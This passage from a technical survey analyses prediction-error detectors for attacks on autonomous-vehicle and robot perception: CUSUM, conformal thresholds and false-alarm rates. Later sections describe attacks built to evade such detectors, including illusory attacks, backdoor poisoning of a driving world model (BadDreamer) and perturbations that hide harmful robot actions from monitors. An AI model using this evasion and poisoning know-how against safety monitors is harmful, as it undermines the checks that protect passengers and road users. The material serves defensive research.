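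A detector that scores by the likelihood under both manoeuvres, with a threshold of 5, would accept the cut-in and flag the jump. It would also flag the car between the lanes, which would be a false alarm if the driver had changed lanes slowly. The forecaster could avoid this by including a slow lane change as another manoeuvre.

The result also depends on the 10% probability that the forecaster gave the cut-in. Had it been 0.1%, the score would have been 7.4 and the detector would have raised a false alarm. The probabilities therefore have to be realistic, and leaderboard results are weak evidence that they are. Xu and colleagues state that they evaluated MoCAR's probabilities for ranking forecasts, not as calibrated uncertainty.

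A forecasting model can also be wrong without its estimated uncertainty rising, as happened with Cao and Bansal's ensemble in the slippery zone. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes the same failure in forecasts for unfamiliar traffic.

### When a false track also fits

The broad forecast in the last column makes the detector much weaker, even though it seems cautious. The gap between the cut-in and the jump shrinks from 16.9 to 2.7, and a threshold of 5 only just catches a car that has supposedly moved seven metres sideways in two seconds. A false position between the lanes also looks almost as normal as staying in the lane.

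A simple limit of three standard deviations has the same problem. With a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the detector flags any error above 1.5 metres. If the standard deviation is 2 metres, an attacker can move the track up to 6 metres, more than the width of a lane, without being flagged.

Schöller's 20 random directions have a similar effect. If a false pedestrian moves at 1.3 metres per second, 25° away from the expected direction, it will be about 2.7 metres from the constant-velocity forecast after 4.8 seconds. The nearest of 20 random forecasts would on average be only about 0.3 metres away. Using random directions would therefore reduce the measured error more for this false pedestrian than it did for real ones.

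Adding forecasts is therefore useful only if they cover the movements road users make and exclude most others. A map helps with this for cars, which mostly follow lanes. Pedestrians can walk in almost any direction, so a forecast that covers all those directions makes a ghost hard to detect.

### Abnormal driving on a simulated highway

Forecast error can also be tested as a detector of abnormal driving. For *Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories for Automated Driving* (Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues, 2021), people drove two cars along a simulated two-lane highway, producing 113 normal scenes and 33 abnormal ones. The abnormal scenes covered 11 types of bad driving, such as tailgating and wrong-way driving. There was no attacker, and the tracks matched the cars' actual movements exactly.

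The main method detects abnormal driving without forecasting. A neural network encodes 1.5 seconds of movement, linking each car to the other with a weight that is higher when their movements are similar. After the network is trained on normal driving, a second step estimates how densely the normal examples fill the space of encoded movements. A car whose encoding falls in a sparse region counts as abnormal, and the most abnormal car determines the score for the frame.

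Wiederer and colleagues compared the main method with seven others. The simplest estimated each car's velocity from its first two positions and measured how far the car then strayed from a straight line at constant speed, which is an ordinary forecast error. Its AUC was 0.831, against 0.863 for the main method. A network that reconstructed each car's track separately had an AUC of only 0.562.

The AUCs overstate how well both leading methods would work as alarms. When set to catch 95% of the abnormal frames, the main method wrongly flagged 50% of the normal ones, and the constant-velocity method flagged 75%. At ten frames per second, the main method would raise five false alarms a second.

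The results by type of manoeuvre are more useful for attack detection:

| Manoeuvre | AUC, constant velocity | AUC, main method |
|---|---|---|
| "Thwarting", which involves strong braking | 0.981 | 0.816 |
| "Aggressive reeving", apparently a cut-in | 0.967 | 0.946 |
| Tailgating | 0.772 | 0.849 |
| Wrong-way driving | 0.632 | 0.732 |

Constant-velocity error was best at finding strong braking and abrupt lane changes, which would be false alarms in attack detection. It was worst at finding a wrong-way driver, probably because a car can travel in the wrong direction at a steady speed. A ghost that moves steadily could escape detection for the same reason.

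The experiment also supports the calculation of horizons. The constant-velocity method worked best on 0.8-second segments and got worse on longer ones. The main method was more stable, but it also raised false alarms. In one normal scene, a car's score rose when it weaved slightly, because the training data contained little weaving.

### Adding up forecast errors over time

A single large error may come from a cut-in, but errors that stay high could mean a lasting change. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with CUSUM, which adds up evidence from successive errors until the sum passes a limit.

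Guo's team used two forecasters, GRIP++ and FQA, on three sets of recorded traffic. They changed one of a vehicle's past positions to make the forecast worse while keeping the track physically plausible. The method came from earlier work on attacking forecasters, but they used it to imitate subtle events, such as a driver steering around debris. They edited the track directly, so the test doesn't show whether an attacker could cause the same change through a camera or LiDAR.

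These are the average displacement errors for GRIP++, in metres:

| Recorded traffic | Unaltered tracks | Altered tracks |
|---|---|---|
| ApolloScape, city | 1.68 | 4.15 |
| NGSIM, highway | 4.35 | 7.89 |
| nuScenes, city | 5.82 | 8.16 |

The alteration raised the error in each set. Guo and colleagues report an average rise of 149% across both forecasters, but the average calculated from their own figures is about 93%. The unaltered highway tracks had a larger error than the altered ApolloScape tracks, so one fixed threshold could not work for both sets.

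CUSUM compares how likely each error is under normal conditions and after the change. Guo and colleagues tested versions of it against two simpler statistical tests on ApolloScape, adjusting all the methods to the same average time before a false alarm. The fastest version used detailed information about both error distributions and needed an average of three samples to detect the change. A version that used only the mean and variance of each distribution took eight, and the simpler tests took 15 and 50.

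A defender would not normally know how an unseen attack changes the errors, so Guo and colleagues propose assuming that the whole error distribution moves up by some minimum amount. When the true shift was 2.5, a detector that assumed a shift of 1 found it, but detectors that assumed 5 or 10 did not. Assuming a small shift is therefore safer for detection, but difficult traffic could also shift the errors that much without an attack.

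The delay in samples understates how long a car would wait. The detector averages the error over a whole forecast, which is six frames long for ApolloScape, so it can't calculate each average until all six frames have arrived. Three samples of delay add to that wait. In one example from the same dataset, the delay was 14 samples.

Overlapping forecasts cause a more serious problem. If a car brakes unexpectedly, every forecast that began before the braking and extends past it will be wrong. With a new six-frame forecast at every frame, one manoeuvre can produce about six large errors in a row. These errors could easily trigger a test that needs only three samples to detect a lasting change. The method works best when successive errors are independent, but a single cut-in makes them depend on one another.

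Later designs allow normal forecast errors to vary. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lets the error distribution change over time, and *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring* models the errors as switching between hidden conditions. Such a detector could treat larger errors as normal at a junction than on an open road.

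## Setting the threshold from normal driving

Defenders rarely have examples of a future attack, so they usually have to base the alarm threshold on attack-free driving. They record the errors on ordinary drives, choose a tolerable false-alarm rate, and set the threshold so that only that fraction of the errors exceeds it. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this with SelfOracle, a monitor for cars that a neural network steers from camera images. They wanted to predict when a car was about to crash or leave the road in weather the network had not been trained on. Neither their tests nor the later tests of SelfOracle included an attacker.

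### SelfOracle's errors and threshold

SelfOracle has five variants. Four are autoencoders, which compress the current image and rebuild it. They don't account for time, and neither does WISER's reconstruction error. The most successful of the four was a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns a probability distribution over the compressed descriptions. The fifth variant, a recurrent network called an LSTM, is the only one that does next-frame prediction. It receives only the earlier frames and predicts the current one.

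Each variant learns from sunny driving and scores a frame by the average squared difference between the real pixels and its own. Squared errors are never negative and a few are much larger than the rest, so Stocco and colleagues fitted them with a Gamma distribution, which has the density

f(e) = β^α e^(α−1) exp(−βe) / Γ(α).

If F is the cumulative distribution and ε the tolerated false positive rate, the threshold is

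θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε).

For one VAE, the fit gave α = 15 and β = 392, so the average error was 15/392, or about 0.038. The threshold is 0.056 for a false positive rate of 5% and 0.065 for 1%.

SelfOracle then averages the errors of the last few frames, so that one odd frame doesn't trigger an alarm. For example, if nine of ten frames have an error of 0.038 and one has an error of 0.20, the average is 0.054, just below the 5% threshold. Averaging prevents a false alarm from a flash of glare, but it can also prevent an alarm for a fake car that appears in only one frame.

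### Results in the simulator

Stocco and colleagues ran 72 simulations with three steering networks on three tracks, some in sunshine and the rest in darkness, rain, snow or fog. They judged the recordings in windows of 30 frames (about three seconds). They counted an alarm as correct if it came in a window that ended 50 frames (a little over four seconds) before the car crashed or left the road.

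| Variant and tolerated rate | Failures predicted | Normal windows flagged, sunshine | Normal windows flagged, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| VAE, 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| LSTM, 5% | 10% | 0% | 0.7% |
| LSTM, 1% | 3.5% | 0% | 0.2% |

In sunshine, the VAE's false positive rate was close to the intended 5%, but the car was driving on the same tracks and in the same weather as in the training data. When conditions changed without causing a failure, the rate rose to more than twice the target at the 5% setting and five times the target at the 1% setting. An hour contains 1,200 three-second windows, so the 5% setting would give roughly 55 false alarms an hour in sunshine and 140 in changed conditions.

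The LSTM's poor result came mostly from its threshold. Its AUC was 0.915, almost the same as the VAE's 0.924, so its errors separated the two kinds of window about as well. But it flagged no sunny windows when the target was 5%, so the fitted threshold was too high. A distribution that fits one network's errors may not fit those of another.

### SelfOracle in new weather and on new roads

Two later studies tested the VAE in the same simulator, with one steering network. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) allowed a false positive rate of 5%, and *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) reported results for a rate of 1%. Both studies used the highest error in each window. Recall here means the share of failures detected, not the share of attacks.

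| Cause of the failures | *ThirdEye*: recall, precision | Grewal et al.: recall, precision |
|---|---|---|
| Severe weather and darkness | 87%, 23% | 95%, 72% |
| Milder weather | 98%, 23% | 84%, 44% |
| Badly trained steering network, sunshine | 74%, 48% | 57%, 65% |

In the first row, the stricter threshold caught more failures when it should have caught fewer, even though both teams used the same 21 simulations. Grewal and colleagues adjusted the window length to each recording's frame rate, which may explain part of the difference. They also reported each method at the threshold that worked best for it, which a defender couldn't choose without examples of failures.

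How errors are combined over a window also matters. In *ThirdEye*, using the average error instead of the highest reduced recall for the badly trained networks from 74% to 24%. Averaging removes harmless spikes, but it also removes some that are useful warnings.

SelfOracle did much worse on a real vehicle. In *MarMot* (2023), a small rover followed a road marked with tape in two circuits that were not in its training data. The threshold was the highest error from seven normal laps of the first circuit, plus 10%. SelfOracle's VAE raised no false alarms, but it caught only about 10% of the failures caused by corrupted images or by physical changes such as an obstacle, and none of those caused by faulty steering networks. On corrupted images in the first circuit, its AUC was 0.256, so normal laps tended to have higher errors than laps that ended in failure. The unfamiliar circuit may have raised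 the error more than the faults did.

The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because the test included only 65 normal laps, or about 32 minutes of driving. The true rate could still be as high as 5.6 an hour at 95% confidence.

*Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously* (Stocco and Tonella, 2020) proposes retraining the detector on data recorded during use, and reports that this greatly reduced false positives. Retraining is a sensible response to new roads and weather, provided the new data contain no attacks.

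### Adding up errors with CUSUM

A single-frame threshold ignores the previous frame's error, and an average forgets errors once they leave its window. CUSUM, which Guo and colleagues ran on forecast errors, keeps a running sum instead. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the error in normal driving, and let z_t = (e_t − μ)/σ. Starting from zero, the test computes

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

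and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a limit h. The allowance k pulls the sum back towards zero while errors are normal. After an alarm the sum starts again, as in *Attack-Aware Multi-Sensor Integration Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation Systems* (2017).

A common choice is k = 0.5 and h = 5. *Efficacy of Statistical and Artificial Intelligence-based False Information Cyberattack Detection Models* (2021) uses these values to look for false data sent to connected vehicles. That detector estimates μ and σ from only three normal readings. With three readings from a Gaussian distribution, the estimate of σ differs from the true value by at least 50% in about a third of cases.

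Here are two invented runs with these settings:

| Frame | Lasting rise: z | Sum | Single jump: z | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 3.2 | −0.3 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 5.8 | −0.2 | 1.5 |

The lasting rise causes an alarm at frame 7, although no single error exceeds two standard deviations. The jump to four standard deviations causes no alarm. A single-frame threshold of three standard deviations would miss the rise and raise an alarm at the jump.

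The two tests can be compared fairly only if they are set to the same false alarm rate. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) does this for CUSUM and a chi-squared detector. If errors are independent and normally distributed, CUSUM with these settings raises a false alarm about every 930 frames, as does a single-frame test with a threshold of 3.07 standard deviations. CUSUM then needs about ten frames to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation, while the single-frame test needs about 52. For a lasting rise of four standard deviations, CUSUM needs two frames and the single-frame test needs one.

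At ten frames a second, one false alarm every 930 frames amounts to 39 an hour. Raising h from 5 to about 15.5 would cut this to one in 1,000 hours, but the time to detect the smaller rise would grow from about one second to three. Both false alarm rates assume that errors are independent from frame to frame, which they are not in traffic. When another car cuts in and keeps the error two standard deviations above normal, the sum grows by 1.5 every frame and crosses even the higher limit after 11 frames.

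### Conformal calibration on a two-armed robot

Conformal prediction sets a threshold without fitting a curve to the errors. Suppose a robot completes seven normal runs and an engineer records the highest score in each. If an eighth normal run is exchangeable with these, meaning that the order of the eight runs carries no information, each run is equally likely to have the highest score. A threshold set at the highest of the seven recorded scores therefore has a one-in-eight chance of flagging the eighth run, whatever the distribution of the scores.

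In general, for n calibration runs and a tolerated false positive rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

The brackets mean rounding up, so with n = 7 and α = 15%, k is 7. For α = 1%, the engineer needs at least 99 normal runs. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which describes a failure detector for robots, omits the correction from n to n + 1 and so treats its stated error level as approximate.

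In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), Ward, Ho and colleagues applied the method to a two-armed robot that plugs in cables at a data centre. A technician steered the robot remotely, and most failures were dropped cables. The team trained a small world model on successful runs only. NVIDIA's Cosmos Tokenizer, a pretrained network, compresses the images from the gripper cameras, and the world model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the next compressed image.

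Their main score is the average of these standard deviations. It measures the model's uncertainty rather than its prediction error, since it doesn't use the next observation. They smoothed the score over 50 steps, giving recent steps more weight, and took the highest value in each run. They also tested ordinary prediction error as a score, and set all thresholds for a tolerated false-alarm rate of 15%.

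Classifying runs by uncertainty was correct for 95% of failed runs and 88% of successful ones. Using prediction error was correct for 88% of each, and using an autoencoder's reconstruction error identified only 46% of the failures. The first two methods are hard to rank because there were only nine failed runs, and their results on those differ by less than one run.

The false positive rate averaged 12%, which looks consistent with the 15% target, but accuracy on successful runs had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across 32 random splits of the data. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the results did not always match the target and think the small number of successful runs is responsible.

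Frames within a run are not exchangeable, since each closely resembles the one before. Using one score per run avoids this problem, but the runs must still be exchangeable. Ward and colleagues note that they may not be, because of changes in the environment, the operator's behaviour, worn hardware or sensor drift. Calibrating the detector in summer and using it in snow would also break this condition. The detector could then raise far more false alarms than its threshold was set to allow, as SelfOracle did in changed conditions.

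Even when the condition holds, the guarantee covers an average over runs, so the false alarms may all fall on journeys through dense city traffic. Rare normal actions cause similar trouble for the robot. Its uncertainty rose when it started to grasp a cable and then gave up, which was not a failure but was rare in the training data. The guarantee also does not cover the share of attacks the detector will catch.

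Some detectors vary the threshold with time. In *Foresight* (2026), the threshold at step t is

δ_t = μ_t + q σ_t,

where μ_t and σ_t are the mean score and a measure of its spread at that step in successful runs, and q comes from the conformal procedure. This could help with Domberg and Schildbach's robot arm, whose normal pick-up caused a larger error than a later fault, provided each pick-up came at about the same step. Car journeys have no such timetable, because the third minute may be a junction on one trip and a motorway on the next.

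A statistical test of many errors together also requires the errors to be independent. Baumgartner, de Souza da Silva and Urteaga (2026), in *Anomaly detection in time-series via inductive biases in the latent space*, test whether a window of rescaled residuals follows a standard normal distribution. Their test needs no hand-tuned threshold, but it assumes that a well-fitted model leaves independent residuals.

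### False alarms per hour

A false positive rate that looks low per frame can still mean frequent false alarms for a passenger. A camera that records ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. At a false positive rate of 4.5%, the lower of the two rates measured for ADoPT, a detector would raise 1,620 false alarms an hour.

The detector could raise an alarm only after three flagged frames in a row. If errors were independent, the probability of three in a row during normal driving would be 0.045³, or about 0.00009, which would give about three false alarms an hour. Requiring six in a row would bring the rate below one in 1,000 hours.

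Real errors come in bursts. Suppose the same 1,620 flagged frames come from cut-ins and similar events that each raise the error for 15 frames. That makes 108 bursts an hour, and every one passes both the three-frame and six-frame tests. The longer test only delays the alarm until half a second after the first flagged frame.

SelfOracle's results also point to dependence between frames. If each frame independently had a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, about 79% of 30-frame windows would contain at least one frame above it, but a window's average error would almost never exceed it. The VAE flagged 4.6% of windows in sunshine, which fits neither calculation.

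One false alarm in 1,000 hours means one in 36 million frames. On the VAE's fitted Gamma curve, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.12, roughly three times the average error, but a few laps of data are not enough to check the curve that far out. To show at 95% confidence that a detector meets this target, an engineer would need about 3,000 hours of varied, attack-free driving with no false alarms. A conformal threshold for one-hour journeys would need at least 999 such journeys for calibration.

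### How likely an attack is, given an alarm

Let r be the number of attacks per hour, d the share that the detector catches, and f the number of false alarms per hour. If each detected attack causes one alarm, the probability that an alarm is due to an attack is

P = rd / (rd + f).

The table assumes the detector catches 90% of attacks. Its attack rates are invented because no reliable figures exist for attacks on cars' perception.

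| False alarms | One attack per 100 hours | One per 10,000 hours | One per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per hour | 0.3% | 0.003% | 0.00003% |
| 1 per 10 hours | 8.3% | 0.09% | 0.0009% |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 90% | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 99.9% | 90% | 8.3% |

If a detector catches 90% of attacks, and there is one attack every 10,000 hours and one false alarm every 1,000 hours, about 11 of every 12 alarms are false. Catching every attack would raise the probability that an alarm is real only from 8.3% to 9.1%. When attacks are this rare, reducing false alarms matters much more than catching more attacks.

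SelfOracle's precision, like the Atari detector's, depends on how often failures occur. In changed conditions, about one window in 17 preceded a failure, and 28% of the VAE's alarms at the 5% setting were correct. If only one window in 1,000 preceded a failure and the error rates stayed the same, about 0.6% of the alarms would be correct.

### Which responses tolerate which rates

The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on what the car does after an alarm, and the limits suggested here are rough judgements. The rate can be highest when the car only logs data. At 108 false alarms an hour, a car that saves ten seconds of data for each one stores 18 minutes of recordings an hour. Human review is harder to scale, because a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive five hours a day would produce 150,000 clips a day at three false alarms per car per hour.

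Frequent false alarms are also tolerable when the response to an alarm is to check another sensor. PhyScout's camera check took about 55 milliseconds, so 1,620 checks an hour would take only about a minute and a half of computing time. These checks could also make the remaining alarms far more credible. If an alarm has an 8.3% chance of being due to an attack, and the second check confirms 95% of real attacks but only 1% of false alarms, then a confirmed alarm has about a 90% chance of being due to an attack. This assumes that the second check's errors are independent of the first's. When a pedestrian causes a large prediction error, the other sensor will often detect the pedestrian too, and the alarm can then be cleared.

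False alarms that slow the car are tolerable perhaps once an hour. A car that drops from 50 to 40 kilometres per hour for five seconds loses only about one second, but at 108 false alarms an hour it would do this about every 33 seconds. *ThirdEye* treats false alarms as an annoyance, less important than missed failures. That is reasonable for a warning or a gentle slowdown, but not for sudden braking, which can injure people.

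After a CUSUM alarm, the vehicles in *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (2016) switch to a human driver or a fail-safe controller. Frequent false alarms would frustrate a human driver, and a fail-safe controller is useful only if it doesn't depend on the suspect sensor. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) also uses a fallback controller, for an aircraft on a runway. Its detector made most of its mistakes near the boundary between situations that end safely and those that end in failure, where similar-looking images can lead to different outcomes.

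A car can avoid some false alarms by ignoring errors that don't affect its plans, such as a wrong forecast for another car behind it that is turning away. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) tests this on forecast failures that no attacker caused. The remaining false alarms included ordinary scenes in which other road users were very close and the forecaster was confident. Unnecessary braking in such scenes could easily cause a collision.

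Hard braking needs the lowest false-alarm rate. At one false alarm in 1,000 hours, the fleet of 10,000 cars would make 50 unnecessary emergency stops a day, each with some risk of a rear-end collision. Even this rate is too high to let a car brake hard on a prediction error unless another sensor confirms the danger.

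## Attacks that cause little prediction error, and attacks on the predictor

A threshold on prediction error catches only attacks that raise the error above it, and some attacks barely raise the error. Others interfere with the predictor, so the size of the error reveals little about perception. Researchers have tested most of the attacks below on digital data or in simulation, and few of these researchers also tested a defence.

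### Objects hidden from first sight

A printed patch that hides a van from the object detector causes a large error in the predicted boxes only if the detector has already reported the van. Suppose two vans of equal size are ahead, and a patch hides one of them from the moment it comes into view. The detector has only ever reported the other van, so the box forecaster predicts one box and the detector reports one box. The mask score is therefore 0. It would be 0.5 if the detector had reported both vans before one disappeared.

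You et al. acknowledge this weakness in 3D-TC2. They expect it to detect a hiding attack that abruptly disrupts an object, but not an adversarial object already on the road as the car approaches. They tested neither case.

Persistent ghost objects pose a similar problem, which the single-scan tests did not cover. You et al. assumed an attacker who knows the internals of both the object detector and 3D-TC2. Such an attacker would do better to keep the ghost in place until it fills MotionNet's one-second history. You et al. cite 2021 work in which researchers tracked a moving vehicle while spoofing its LiDAR, but they leave attacks on consecutive scans to future work.

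The need for consistency makes these attacks harder. If the object detector would report the van at 80 metres but the patch works only within 30, the car tracks the van for 50 metres before its box disappears, and an attack detector can flag the disappearance. The patch therefore has to work at every distance and angle from the point where the object detector would first report the van. A ghost has to enter the scene where a real object could, for instance at the edge of the sensor's range, and then move like one.

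An independent sensor can help because a patch on a van doesn't remove the van's LiDAR points. A car could look for solid objects in the LiDAR data that have no matching camera box. Xu and colleagues tested the reverse comparison in PhyScout, which used camera keypoints to expose a false obstacle. But PhyScout's rule for hidden objects starts from a box that disappears, so it may not help with a van that never had one. Some attacks also target both sensors. MSF-ADV, a 2021 attack that You and colleagues mention, aims to make an object invisible to both camera and LiDAR.

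### When attacked and normal observations have the same distribution

There is a statistical limit on every detector, whatever score it uses. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, apply it to agents that act on a sequence of observations. Let P be the distribution of whole sequences of observations and actions without an attack, and Q their distribution under attack. If a detector has a false positive rate α and a detection rate D, then

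α ln(α / D) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α) / (1 − D)) ≤ KL[P ‖ Q].

When P and Q are identical, the right-hand side is 0, so D must equal α. The detector flags attacked sequences as often as normal ones, which is no better than chance. Franzmeyer and colleagues call such an attack a perfect illusory attack. An ε-illusory attack allows a divergence of up to ε between P and Q.

For a false positive rate of 3%, the inequality gives these upper limits:

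| KL divergence | Detection rate, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 0.01 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 17% |
| 1 | 69% |

The divergence adds up over independent sequences, so 100 attacked episodes with a divergence of 0.01 each have a total divergence of 1. A defender who observes enough episodes may therefore detect an attack with a small divergence per episode, but not a perfect illusory attack, because its divergence is zero.

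A one-step example shows what the attacker gives up to avoid detection. An agent starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3, and has to choose the action that suits the state. An attacker who always shows it the wrong state reduces its average reward from 1 to 0. But the agent then observes A two thirds of the time instead of one third, which makes the attack detectable over many episodes. To keep the usual frequencies, the attacker shows the wrong state every time the real one is A, but only half the time when it is B. The agent then observes A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Because it sometimes sees the true state, its average reward is 1/6 rather than 0.

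The conditions for a perfect attack are hard to meet. The attacker has to control everything the agent observes, and the agent must have no separate reward signal that would reveal its failures. The attacker also has to know how the environment responds to each of the agent's actions, so that the false observations respond correctly. Franzmeyer and colleagues gave their attacker this knowledge. To attack a car this way, an attacker would have to simulate what every sensor should record as the car steers and brakes, fast enough to replace the real data.

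The tests used four simulated control tasks with observations of at most 17 numbers, not images. A perfect attack was fairly easy to construct in these tasks because the starting states were symmetric, so a mirrored start was as probable as the real one. Streets don't have this symmetry. The detector learned from unattacked episodes and used a CUSUM test with a threshold set to flag 3% of normal episodes. The table gives results for balancing a pendulum and a pole on a cart (CartPole). SA-MDP is an earlier attack that was not designed to avoid detection.

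| Attack | Pendulum: flagged | Pendulum: reward | CartPole: flagged | CartPole: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | −189 | 3.2% | 500 |
| SA-MDP, limit 0.2 | 100% | −1,387 | 100% | 9 |
| ε-illusory, limit 0.2 | 3.6% | −980 | 3.7% | 11 |
| Perfect illusory, limit 1 | 3.0% | −1,205 | 3.1% | 30 |

The detector was almost useless against the illusory attacks, although they did nearly as much damage as SA-MDP. Avoiding detection can weaken an attack much more than this. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, SA-MDP reduced the reward to −1,571 at a limit of 0.05, while the ε-illusory attack reduced it only to −181.

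Ten people also watched videos of the pendulum and the cart. They recognized the earlier attacks with high accuracy but judged ε-illusory videos to be suspicious about as often as normal ones. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The limit applies only to the data that the detector uses. If the attacker controls the camera but not the LiDAR, the joint distribution of their data will usually change under attack, even if the camera images alone look normal. Franzmeyer and colleagues call for better protection of sensor channels, including in hardware, but did not test any such protection.

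Trusted history also restricts an attacker who starts late, because the false scene has to continue from one that the victim has already observed correctly. If a car has tracked a stationary lorry, for example, the attacker could make the lorry seem to pull away at 3 m/s². The lorry's apparent position would be wrong by two metres after 1.2 seconds. A clean history would therefore delay a large deception by a second or more, but it wouldn't prevent one. The experiments did not test a late start, since their perfect attacks began with the first observation.

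### A predictor trained on poisoned data

An attacker can also tamper with the predictor's training. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) assumed that a developer fine-tunes a driving world model on video clips, a few of which an attacker has altered. The attack aims to make an oncoming delivery rider in yellow vanish from the model's predicted future, while the model predicts normally when no such rider is present.

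The world model, VaViM, predicts four frames from the previous four frames of a front camera. A second network, VaVAM, uses VaViM's internal features to plan the car's path. These are the results for clips in which the rider was visible in all four past frames:

| Result | No altered clips | 2.5% altered | 5% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider missing from all predicted frames | 18.8% | 86.2% | 92.5% |
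| Car continues when it should yield | 17.5% | 83.8% | 90.3% |
| Both | 12.5% | 70.0% | 86.2% |

The attacker never altered the paths VaVAM learned from, so the unsafe plans probably came from the world model. Ordinary validation would not have exposed the problem, because the poisoned models did slightly better than the clean one on video quality and path error in normal clips. The trigger was fairly specific, but with 5% of clips altered, a rider in blue also disappeared from 34.2% of predictions.

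This attack would raise the error of a detector that compares predicted and observed frames, because the camera still shows the rider that the predicted frame wrongly omits. A car that responded to the error by acting on the predicted frame, as Lin and colleagues' Atari agents did, would drive as if the road were clear. Poisoning might also teach a predictor to expect the effects of a later attack on the camera, which would keep the error low, but Shuai and colleagues did not test this.

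Comparing the poisoned model with a separately trained predictor could reveal the backdoor. The clean model lost the rider in 18.8% of clips and the more heavily poisoned one in 92.5%. If both processed the same clips, then in at least 92.5 − 18.8 = 73.7% of them the poisoned model lost the rider while the clean one kept it. The comparison could therefore work well, but its false positive rate would need to be measured on ordinary traffic, where two unpoisoned models also disagree. It would fail if the developer fine-tuned both models on the same altered clips.

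Shuai and colleagues leave detection and removal of the backdoor to future work. They tested one driving system on recorded video with riders edited in, and no car drove the planned paths.

### Altered maps, boxes and measurements

Some world models take inputs besides camera images, such as a road map and 3D boxes that mark where vehicles are. In *When World Models Dream Wrong*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) perturbed the map and boxes given to two video generators, with full access to the models' weights. They aimed to change what happens in the generated video while keeping the picture quality high. In one example, a green light became red, and in another, a vehicle disappeared.

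For the stronger generator, DriveDreamer2, human raters judged 55% of the targeted attacks successful, while the language model GPT-5 judged 30% successful. Automatic screening may therefore miss changes that people notice. The study gives no comparable rate for unattacked videos, so some apparent successes may have been the generator's ordinary mistakes.

The effects on other driving software were modest. Replacing clean generated videos with attacked ones in an object detector's training data lowered its mean average precision from 31.7 to 30.4. In a planning test with the older DriveDreamer, the average path error rose from 0.29 to 0.33 metres and the collision rate from 0.15% to 0.19%.

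Guo and colleagues attacked video generators rather than detectors, but a next-frame detector that uses a map has the same weakness. If an attacker moves a junction on the map, the predicted image will be wrong even though the camera is working correctly. An attacker who also controls the camera could try to make its image match the false map. A defender could get the predictor's inputs from sources the attacker can't reach, for example by measuring the steering angle directly. Guo and colleagues propose a broader safety checker for generated video but don't test one.

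Predictors that take lists of measurements as input are vulnerable too. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used live data from a test vehicle to test networks that predict a car's own path from 97 numbers describing the car, the lane and nearby road users. The final error was below 0.08 metres with unaltered data, but changing each number by up to 0.05 raised it to as much as about eight metres.

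The same limit of 0.05 applied to every number, regardless of its unit. For a position in metres, this is five centimetres. For lane curvature in the usual unit of 1/m, it is the difference between a straight road and a bend with a radius of 20 metres. Some of the changes may therefore have been physically large, and a simple comparison with a trusted map could detect those. The predictions did not control the vehicle.

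### Harmful actions with a similar predicted future

A world-action model predicts both a robot's next actions and the images that should follow. An engineer might hope to check the actions by inspecting those images. *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) tested whether an attacker could make the actions fail while changing the predicted images less.

The attack added perturbations of at most about eight grey levels, out of 255, to a simulated robot's camera images. One version was designed only to change the actions. A second version was also designed to keep the predicted images close to those the model would have produced without an attack. The table gives the share of tasks completed in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, for two types of model. The joint model predicts images and actions together, while the IDM model first predicts the future and then derives the actions from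 it.

| Model | No attack | Random noise | Attack on actions | Attack that also preserves the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 98.1% | 71.0% | 61.5% | 63.0% |
| IDM | 98.4% | 75.2% | 66.1% | 67.0% |

Random noise within the same limit was enough to cause most of the damage, so these models were fragile even without a carefully designed attack. The second version brought the attacked predictions only slightly closer to the clean ones, reducing the average distance between them from 14.01 to 13.04, or about 7%.

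Comparing individual episodes gives stronger evidence against checking only the predicted images. Failed episodes tended to have larger changes in the actions than successful ones, but the changes in the predicted images overlapped considerably between the two groups. A monitor that checked only those images would have had difficulty distinguishing failed episodes from successful ones. Li and colleagues did not test such a monitor, so they report no detection rate for it.

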